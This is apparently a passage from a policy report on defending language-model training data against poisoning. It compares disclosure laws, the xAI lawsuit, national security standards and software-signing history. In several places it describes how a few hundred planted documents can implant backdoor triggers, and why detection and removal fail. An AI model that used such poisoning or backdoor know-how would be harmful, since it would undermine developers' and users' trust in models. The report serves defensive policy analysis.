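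The document also seems to omit one source, the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned in large numbers. Johnston found that it mentions only web pages and commercial arrangements with third parties.

A detection program classified all of Anthropic's disclosure as AI-written, and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". That wouldn't matter if the content were accurate and specific. But when Johnston gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, some of the phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. If a chatbot can produce much the same document without any facts about the company's data, readers can't be learning much from Anthropic's disclosure.

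Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. It states that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote only that theirs may. xAI also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Smaller companies have written similar statements. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which could describe almost any dataset.

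Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of compliance with California's law. The AI Accountability Lab has counted and graded the EU summaries, but reviews of the California documents cover only a few companies. These companies are the large developers with the most lawyers, so the many small developers the law covers may be complying better or worse.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* sets out its three constitutional claims.

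One of xAI's arguments relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, that trade secrets are property, and that publishing a trade secret destroys its value. To show that it treats the data as secret, xAI said it has confidentiality rules for employees and lets staff open the stored data only for limited periods, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

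xAI also argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Its remaining claim is that the law is too vague to follow, since nobody has defined how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal heard arguments on 23 February and denied the request on 4 March.

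The result depended largely on how strictly the judge thought the law should be reviewed. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, the category that covers advertising and product information, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial state interest and a law that directly advances it without being more extensive than necessary.

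Even on the test that was easier for California, Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). In passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he said that consumer curiosity alone generally isn't a substantial interest, and left open whether later evidence would show that California had a better one. He thought the law was probably not too vague. He also criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

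xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California filed its answer in July, and several outside groups supported it with briefs of their own, including a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups led by Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) ally Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the lawsuit, and developers must keep complying in the meantime.

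### Summaries that help both sides

xAI is most persuasive about what rivals could learn. Developers do compete on their choice of data, and a company can't make a secret private again after winning its case. In its September reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also doubts that customers care. The complaint, quoted by the National Law Review, describes them as "far more interested" in how a product performs than in technical details about datasets.

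California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias. It calls this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state adds that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that make accurate facts about products public, because large AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work.

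The summaries already posted help both sides. They show that a company can describe its data without revealing anything a rival could copy, which weakens xAI's trade-secret claim. xAI has itself posted a California summary and has since published one in Europe for Grok 4.5. But the summaries are vague, which makes it hard for California to show that they inform anyone, and under intermediate scrutiny the state has to show that the law advances its aims. A more demanding law would do more for consumers, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

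### What a loss would mean for a more precise law

A law against poisoning would need to require more detailed disclosures, such as the names of Common Crawl releases or file hashes. Whether such a law could survive depends on why California lost.

A ruling that strict scrutiny applies would do the most damage. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if AB 2013 fails that test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including those unrelated to AI. Keeping backdoors out of widely used software is a more important purpose than helping shoppers, but the state would have to show that publishing source lists prevents backdoors, and it has no confirmed attack on a major product to cite. A court might also reasonably ask why developers couldn't report the details to the state in confidence, since confidential records would be enough for a recall if officials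 passed warnings on to the affected developers.

If xAI won on its trade-secret claim instead, a requirement to disclose lists of sources would be the hardest to defend. One for hashes would be easier to defend, because a hash of a private file reveals practically nothing about its contents. Rivals could learn from a hash of a public file that the developer used that file, but little more.

A ruling that the law is too vague might even help, because legislators could respond by requiring more precise information. Requiring developers to name each Common Crawl release they used would be much clearer than requiring "a high-level summary".

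California could also win without the ruling protecting a stricter law. It argues partly that AB 2013 demands very little, which it couldn't say about a law requiring full source lists. Judge Danielle Forrest was already concerned about this at the November hearing and asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

Developers might also object that they can't supply the detail. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this objection to another California bill, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. That information often doesn't exist, because nobody has a complete record of who owns what on the web. The objection is much weaker for release names and hashes, because a developer can look these up in its own records or compute a hash of any file it has kept.

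### Why vague wording pays

If two developers give the same vague answer about how they clean and process their data, the one that spends a million dollars a year searching it for planted text looks no better to customers than the one that only removes duplicates.

A developer that pays for the search could describe it, but if poison got through anyway, an angry customer could cite the description against the developer. A vague sentence carries little such risk. Shen and colleagues point out that fuller disclosure also makes copyright and privacy lawsuits more likely, so a developer may rationally prefer the weaker penalties for not complying. At $2,500 per violation, those penalties would equal the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case only after 600,000 violations.

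The questions about personal and consumer information work the same way. A developer can truthfully write that its data "may include" such information if it has never checked, but not if it has checked and found some. Checking costs money, and finding some makes the disclosure more embarrassing. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose poisoned data, but a similarly worded question about it would give them the same reasons not to check.

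### Would named sources help researchers find poison?

Supporters of the law could reply that disclosure helps even if developers don't check their data, because it lets other people check it. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief arguing that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and contamination with test questions. By the same reasoning, undisclosed data could also conceal poison.

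Naming public datasets would help somewhat, because researchers would know whom to warn and perhaps which datasets to search first. But researchers can already search these datasets without knowing who trained on them, as Zhang and colleagues did with FineWeb. Naming private datasets would help even less, since outsiders couldn't get the files.

The posted documents don't provide even that. OpenAI's California page, for instance, refers only to "publicly available data". Bonta's office could try to improve this without a new law by advising developers that the "sources" of a public dataset include its name and version. That would probably provoke another lawsuit, so his office has good reason to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision.

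## Government standards that address poisoned data directly

The EU and California wrote their disclosure rules mainly to help copyright holders and consumers. Other official texts address poisoned data directly, and some call for the page-level records that the European summaries lack. Most of these texts are voluntary. Congress has passed a law on the subject, but it will bind AI companies only through contract terms that the Pentagon must first write.

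### Advice from American agencies and their allies

The fullest American guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Much of it follows the recommendations that Carlini and colleagues made to dataset maintainers.

The agencies ask curators such as LAION that publish indexes to attach a hash to every item, download the items again periodically, and remove or flag any that have changed. Curators should also certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Collectors such as Wikipedia should copy articles in random order, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them.

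Users should compare hashes as they download the data, discard any data that fails, and sign the dataset when they bring it in. They should then keep it in a signed database where each change creates a new entry, signed by the person who made the change. If the database fails its check before a training run, they should abort the run and audit the data.

These steps would make it hard for an intruder or a dishonest employee to alter stored data unnoticed. They work less well for pictures on the live web. In Conceptual Captions 3M, 1.8 million pictures no longer matched their hashes after five years. Looking at each one for five seconds would take a curator 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

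The agencies concede that hashes offer little protection for text crawled from the web, because no trusted reviewer ever approved an original version. They suggest relying on consensus instead. A developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This works less well for text, because most original writing appears in one place. A consensus rule would drop the pear-tree forum and keep articles that the Pravda network had republished across its own sites.

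The agencies also recommend that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid using it until some "trust infrastructure" exists. Taken literally, this would stop most university groups from using FineWeb and DCLM.

The agencies' most promising suggestion is that users "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a lot because it gives providers a reason not to check, as California's law does. Ideally, the agencies want providers to describe their filters and supply test results, which would be harder to do without checking anything. HalfLife could produce such results for planted comments.

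If there are only a few poisoned examples, the agencies advise adding clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. This advice looks out of date, because later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data does little to stop a backdoor.

None of the guidance is binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review the guidance. The shared tools and archives have hardly changed since. The hash check in img2dataset is still optional, Common Crawl's files still lack published checksums, and Wikimedia has not announced random ordering or a review period. Companies may have adopted more of the advice inside their own systems, where outsiders can't see it.

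### An address and a time for each page

British officials assumed that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) therefore concentrates on records that would help afterwards.

Under the code, developers "shall" document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. The documentation "should" include at least the source (such as the URL of the scraped page) and the date and time of collection. The stated purpose is to let developers check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

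In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A developer could therefore claim to follow the code after recording that it used Common Crawl, without keeping the page addresses that make tracing possible. The whole code is also voluntary. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, but endorsing a voluntary code doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

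Keeping the addresses would also cost very little. Suppose that an address takes up 100 bytes and a timestamp 8. For the 9.7 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication:

9.7 × 10⁹ × 108 bytes ≈ 1.05 × 10¹² bytes, or about a terabyte.

That fits on one ordinary disk. Common Crawl already supplies both facts with every page, so a corpus maker or developer only has to keep them.

Deduplication makes the records less reliable. If an attacker posted the same text on ten forums, a corpus maker would normally keep one copy and its address. A warning that named one of the other nine forums would not match the recorded address. Developers would also need the addresses of the discarded copies, or would have to search for the planted text itself.

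The code requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, but not for datasets. It does require "data custodians" to keep an inventory of their assets and track versions. Data custodians include anyone who controls the integrity of data used for AI, so the term could cover Common Crawl and Hugging Face if they chose to follow the code.

Britain took the text to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the provisions on training data word for word, including the "should". ETSI adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

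That deadline applies to standards bodies, not to AI companies. Estonia's version took effect at the end of 2025. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to implement the EU AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, such as Article 15 on high-risk systems. But a separate committee is writing the standards that will support the Act.

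A company that wants to prove it complies may also have to wait, because ETSI was still developing its assessment method in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's article from May gives no adoption figures. Some developers may already keep page-level records for their own reasons.

### China's 5% limit

China issued two relevant national standards in April 2025, and both took effect that November. One covers generative AI services offered to the public, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The other is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

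Under the service standard, a company must examine a random sample from each source, such as a website or public dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and must not train on data from any source that exceeds the limit.

The rule mainly controls content. The 29 risks that count towards the 5% include incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement. Planted falsehoods might count as "false and harmful information", but a trigger followed by gibberish doesn't fit any obvious category. According to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean safety or security, and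 CSET mostly translated it as "safety" in the service standard because that standard deals more with accidents than with deliberate sabotage.

The limit would be far too high to stop an attack even if inspectors recognised every poisoned page. A forum with 10,000 pages, 250 of them poisoned, would be at 2.5% and would pass. In a large corpus, a manual sample would almost certainly miss the poison. Assessors must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand. If 250 of 9.7 billion documents are poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one is about

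4,000 × 250 ÷ (9.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Automated checks must cover at least 10% of the data, so they would probably include about 25 of the planted documents. But assessors run these checks with keyword lists and classifiers meant to find forbidden content.

The standards address attacks in two places. The service standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. This requirement is hard to meet because nobody has a reliable way to find an unknown trigger. The data standard recommends screening for poison that makes a model generally worse and for poison that produces wrong answers to particular inputs. This screening is optional in the assessment, so a company can pass without it.

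To pass, a company must record where its samples came from. It must store the web address with any sample taken from a website. For a sample taken from somebody else's dataset, it must store the dataset's name, the organisation behind it, and any source information the sample already carries. Assessors check at least 1,000 samples. Under the service standard, they also look for timestamps on data the company collected itself. That includes anything it downloaded from a list of links, so pictures downloaded using an index like LAION-5B would count.

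Companies must also use several sources for each type of data, and each source must supply at least 1%. If every website counted separately, no corpus could draw on more than 100 of them, so the rule presumably refers to broader categories, such as websites, suppliers and users. Using several sources makes a company less dependent on one bad supplier, but it doesn't remove 250 poisoned documents from any of them.

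The service standard is officially "recommended", according to a catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025). It probably carries more weight in practice, because it was written to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion, and companies that have to register therefore have good reason to follow it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also describes an earlier draft as a supporting document for the binding 2023 regulations on generative AI services.

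Chinese companies also know what the standard contains, since Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. But they may not follow it closely. CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while companies are competing so hard and releasing new models so quickly.

### What the Pentagon may require

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the Secretary of Defense to go beyond advice and write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover tampering, theft, incident reporting and supply chain risks, including data poisoning. The law counts the data used to develop a system as part of that system.

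The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to follow the framework. Common Crawl and the corpus makers would have no duties unless they signed a contract with the department, but a developer with such a contract would be responsible for the data it took from them.

If the Pentagon's contracts required page-level records or signed datasets, civilian users of the same model would benefit too, because a developer is unlikely to pretrain a separate model for one customer. The contracts could also require the certificates that the NSA recommends.

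But Congress left the content of the requirements almost entirely open. The section doesn't mention hashes, signatures or page addresses, and it requires the Secretary to weigh security against the risk of slowing AI development. It set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress, but none for the framework or the contract terms. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department the same 180 days to adopt its own AI security policy. That policy must address supply chain attacks, but Section 1512 doesn't mention data poisoning by name.

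It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the framework or put any of it into contracts. Congress wanted it to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive information. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to start on 10 November. One likely reason is that companies were struggling to meet the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes the short- and medium-term fixes that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined by late October. New rules about training data would probably have to wait for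 those fixes or go into contracts some other way.

Officials can change purchasing rules quickly when they want to. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, had issued AI terms for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking. The same month, the Pentagon sent its buyers new AI guidance in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a bill that would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. It had not become law as of October.

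### One planted corpus under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher finds 250 planted documents in a popular public corpus and publishes their source URLs. The table shows what each instrument would have contributed.

| Instrument | Legal force | Records available | Who has to act | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Advice | Signed dataset versions and a log of changes | Nobody | No official check |
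| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Source of public data; page address and time recommended | Developers that adopted it | ETSI's method was unfinished in January 2026 |
| China's two standards | Recommended, but support registration | Page address or dataset name for each sample; timestamps for a company's own crawls | Companies that follow them | Assessors sample the records |
| US defence law | Binds the Pentagon; reaches contractors through contract terms | Depends on the framework | Contractors, once terms exist | Depends on the framework |

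China's data standard comes closest to guaranteeing records that would show whether a developer's copy of the corpus included the planted pages. A developer that downloaded the corpus ready-made could satisfy the British code by writing down the corpus's name, which wouldn't show this. The Chinese standard would require the developer to keep any page addresses that came with the documents. But the corpus maker may not have included them, and the standard puts no duty on a corpus maker that doesn't offer an AI service.

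The British code is clearer about what the records are for, and its timestamps would help if an attacker had controlled a page for only a few months. With the NSA's signed versions, a developer could identify which edition of the corpus it had used, which would be enough if only one edition was poisoned.

After finding the documents, a developer that followed the British code would have to warn the businesses running its model about any threat it couldn't fix, and those businesses would have to tell their users. A Chinese company would have to respond promptly under its emergency plan. Neither would have to tell other developers who had trained on the same corpus. None of these instruments requires the corpus maker to recall it, Common Crawl to flag the pages, or Hugging Face to alert people who had already downloaded the corpus.

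The records would also stay private, so the researcher still couldn't find out which models were exposed. The EU's AI Office could ask the developers. A developer could answer within a day or so if it had kept page addresses, but might not be able to answer at all if it had kept only the name "Common Crawl".

More guidance alone is unlikely to change this, since new standards did not by themselves raise signing rates among software publishers. A government that buys AI could instead copy the British provision on page addresses and collection times into its contracts, changing "should" to "shall" to make it mandatory.

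## Software signing and web certificates: what happened when checks became compulsory

The evidence on signing rates comes from software, which has long had a similar problem. Most programs include packages, code that other people have written and uploaded to a public registry. An attacker who replaces a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. A signature lets users check that a package came from its usual publisher, but registries differ in how hard they push publishers to sign.

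*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) uses differences between registries to study what makes people sign software. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. PyPI, its Python counterpart, removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018 and dropped the old type of signature in May 2023. Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It doesn't require signatures, but Docker's own software includes a signing tool. Hugging Face lets people sign changes to their repositories and has no stated policy on signing.

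The researchers ran a quasi-experiment, treating the registries' different rules as if they were experimental treatments, because they couldn't assign publishers to registries at random. This works only if publishers on the four registries would behave alike under the same rules. The researchers looked at packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023.

| Registry | Approach to signing | Signed, 2015–2023 | Signed in 2023 | Valid share of signatures, 2015–2023 | Signed and valid, 2015–2023 |
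|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 94.1% | 97.1% | 68.5% | 64% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own tool | 2.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| Hugging Face | No policy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.2% | 0.01% |

The last column is the share signed multiplied by the share of those signatures that were valid. Maven Central's figure is about 25 times Docker Hub's, even though nearly a third of Maven Central's signatures were not valid.

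### What moved publishers and what didn't

The amount of signing varied with registry policy, both in the gap between Maven Central and the other registries and in changes over time. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry stopped encouraging it. Signing on Docker Hub rose from early 2020, a few months after the site began showing more about where images came from.

Registries with better signing tools tended to have better signatures. Docker Hub's perfect score is partly guaranteed because its tool won't upload a bad signature, but a good tool should block bad signatures. On Maven Central, most failures came from expired keys. The researchers counted these signatures as invalid even if the key was still good when the publisher signed, so 68.5% is a harsh figure.

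News of attacks had no visible effect on signing. In April 2019, a breach at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there did not change significantly. Signing also did not change on any of the registries after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used business software. New government guidance and industry standards had no visible effect either.

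A package that has been signed once is much more likely to be signed again. If an earlier version had a signature, the chance that a given version was signed rose from 2.5% to 88.3% on Docker Hub and from 1.2% to 42.6% on PyPI. The researchers conclude that setting up signing is the main obstacle. That is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if a few security-minded publishers signed everything and everyone else signed nothing.

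Comparing four platforms can't settle much about causes. Only Maven Central requires signatures and only Docker Hub has its own signing tool, so something else about either platform could be responsible. Maven Central's rule is also older than the data, so signing rates before and after it can't be compared. When PyPI discouraged signing in 2018, the test found a significant change on Docker Hub too, where nothing relevant had happened. The researchers also looked only for effects within six months of an event. Still, the gap between 94.1% and 2.5% is so large that the rule probably explains most of it.

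The Hugging Face figures are for models, and each signature covers one change to a repository. In 2023 people made 2.02 million changes to the models in the study and signed about 1,240 of them. Of those signatures, 296 were valid. The figures don't include datasets, where signing may well be no better.

### PyPI and npm after 2023

In November 2024 PyPI introduced attestations, signed records of which code repository and automated build produced a file. The publisher has no long-lived key to lose, because a service called Sigstore issues a temporary certificate tied to the build's identity. PyPI had found that many of the old signatures couldn't be verified, and it now checks every attestation on upload and rejects any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024).

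Projects that use PyPI's recommended upload method with the standard tool produce attestations by default, according to Sigstore. The forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that 20 of the top 360 packages had them at launch. In 2025, 17% of all uploads had them (PyPI, 2025), compared with 0.2% that had the old signatures in their last year, according to the four-registry study. A good default therefore greatly increased signing without compulsion, though about five in six uploads still had no attestation.

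The pattern is similar on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Among packages that release regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found attestations on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

PyPI did require publishers to secure their accounts. In May, PyPI (2023) announced that every project maintainer would need two-factor login by the end of the year, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. The rule has covered all users since 1 January 2024. PyPI had earlier offered 4,000 free hardware keys, paid for by Google, to maintainers of the most downloaded 1% of projects.

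GitHub, which runs npm, waited longer. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud took over maintainers' accounts and inserted malicious code into their packages, and GitHub removed more than 500 affected packages. GitHub explained in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it had meant to let safer publishing methods spread "organically", but that attackers were not waiting. That December it cancelled all of npm's older permanent access tokens, according to *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

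Since July 2026, the current version of npm's software has run packages' installation scripts only if the user allows it. GitHub expects that from about January 2027, automated tokens will no longer be able to publish a package without a person's approval (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

This qualifies the finding that attacks don't matter. Attacks didn't persuade thousands of separate publishers to sign, but one bad enough attack did persuade the company that sets the rules for all of them to act. Npm's operator had to clean up the damage itself, much as Hugging Face did after its breach, whereas nobody running a text archive has yet had to clean up after poisoned text.

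### Signing without checking

For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security specialists at 13 organisations. All 18 said their teams signed their finished products, so the interviews are better evidence of why firms don't sign or check more than of why some never start signing.

Ten of the specialists complained about managing keys. Others mentioned a shortage of expertise, managers who didn't value the time spent on signing, and customers who never asked for signatures. One said that, as far as he knew, none of his customers verified the signatures his company supplied. Another said of his own team's code changes, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Only three said their teams ever checked signatures on outside packages.

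Attacks and new standards had little effect here either. None of the four specialists whose organisations had suffered attacks reported a change in how they signed. But one said his company signed largely because platforms would otherwise block its software, which is the kind of pressure Maven Central applies.

Newer tools solve part of this. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues found in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* that Sigstore makes keys easier to handle, but firms still struggle to fit it into their existing systems and worry about privacy. The 17 people interviewed appear to be nearly the same group as in the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation.

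A downloader can also enforce checks. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro tried the setting on the 1,000 most downloaded packages, and 16 failed to install. A single release caused 14 of the failures. It was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

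He then applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks, and it flagged 17. Most of the others belonged to packages that had never had attestations, so the attacker had none to omit. He estimated that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. Half of the 41 were online for about three hours or less before somebody had them removed.

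Malicious code can carry a valid attestation. In May 2026 attackers took over a legitimate project's automated build and released 84 malicious package files, all with genuine attestations. The attestations accurately named the project and the build process, according to SLSA (2026), which sets standards for such records, but the build was running the attackers' code.

### Signed models, unsigned copies

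Signing has begun to spread to AI models. Nvidia, for instance, signs the models in its NGC catalogue. But many people run compressed copies made by someone else, which the original signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly.

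For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The makers could have recorded these settings with almost no effort.

Filtered corpora have the same problem. If Common Crawl signed its releases, the signatures would not cover the processed text in FineWeb. An outsider would have to repeat the processing with the same software and settings to confirm that nobody had added anything. A corpus maker could at least sign a statement listing the releases it started from, the version of its code, and the hash of the result.

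*Sentry* (2025) proposes a system for authenticating datasets as well as models, and the Coalition for Secure AI's signing plan could include datasets too. There is no public figure for how many datasets are signed.

### How browsers made logging universal

Browsers made checking web certificates compulsory for nearly everyone, which went further than the checks on software signatures. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. Browsers trust many authorities, and historically any of them could issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority put every site at risk. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

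Engineers at Google responded with certificate transparency, which became a published specification in 2013. It works like this:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The authority normally includes the timestamps in the certificate it gives the website.
4. The browser refuses the connection if the timestamps are missing.
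5. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A log's operator can't quietly rewrite it either. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single top hash, which changes if any entry changes. Proving that a certificate is one of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes. For a log with a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

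Someone with a false certificate must therefore either leave it out of the logs, and have browsers reject it, or log it where the real owner can see it. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec first admitted to 23 such test certificates, then found 164 more for existing websites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

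Google introduced the requirement in its Chrome browser in stages. It started in 2015 with the most expensive type of certificate, added all new Symantec certificates in June 2016, and extended the rule to every public certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, and Firefox in 2025. Certificates issued before Chrome's 2018 deadline lasted at most 39 months, so the last exempt ones had expired by mid-2021. Since then, practically every public website that works in Chrome has had a logged certificate.

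Most website owners did nothing, and many never knew about the requirement, because the certificate authorities did the work. If an authority had refused, the certificates it sold would have produced an error page in the most popular browser.

Browsers have also made mistakes with strict checks. An earlier scheme let a website tell browsers to accept only certain keys, but a site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors. Few sites used it, many of those set it up wrongly, and Chrome removed it, as Santos-Grueiro recounts.

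Logs also help only if somebody reads them. In February 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, began issuing certificates without permission for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs all along, but they came to light only in September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them.

### Training data has no browser

Chrome could impose its rule because websites reach most of their visitors through it. No program has that position between a corpus and a training run, since developers download the files with software they choose and can turn off any check they find inconvenient. Hugging Face could change its library's defaults, but that wouldn't affect a company that crawls the web itself. Google also had its own reason to act, since the false certificates had targeted its users.

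A bigger difference is that a corpus maker knows less about what it would be signing. The publisher of a Java package usually wrote the code, or at least decided what went into it, whereas a corpus maker did not write the pages it collected. A rule requiring signatures on every corpus could match Maven Central's 97% signing rate without removing any planted comments.

The same difference limits what a public log could do. A certificate log works because the owner of google.com can easily tell that a certificate isn't Google's. A dataset log of the kind Carlini and colleagues proposed would let LAION notice a version it never released. But no one can recognise poisoned pages as easily in a log of web pages. The pear-tree forum's owner might recognise a spam comment, but has little reason to check what Common Crawl captured.

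Failures are also much harder to see with training data. An unlogged certificate produces an error page, and the site's owner hears about it within minutes. Malicious packages often steal passwords or break things, so people find them within hours, which is why a one-day wait works so well. A backdoor can stay hidden indefinitely, so waiting even a year before training on a corpus achieves little unless somebody examines it in the meantime. Waiting does help with text that a website's own moderators would remove during that time.

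### Rules that could still work

The finding about compulsion still applies to hashes, signatures and records of where data came from, because a program can check whether these are present and correct. If Hugging Face required them, most publishers would probably comply, as they do on Maven Central. If it only recommended them, past adoption rates suggest that a few percent would. Building them into the upload tool by default might lead to a level of adoption somewhere in between, as it did on PyPI.

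If Hugging Face required signatures, it would also need to provide the signing tool. Maven Central's publishers had to manage their own keys, and nearly a third of their signatures failed the researchers' test. Hugging Face could tie signatures to publishers' logins and reject bad ones on upload, as PyPI does with attestations. The interviews also suggest that hardly anyone would verify signatures by hand, so the library would have to do it.

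It could begin with the most popular datasets, give publishers several months' notice, and help those who have trouble. PyPI and Chrome both introduced their rules gradually and kept their users. Chrome's case also suggests giving the work to as few organisations as possible. A rule for Common Crawl and a handful of corpus makers would cover a great deal of text without requiring any work from the millions of people who wrote it.

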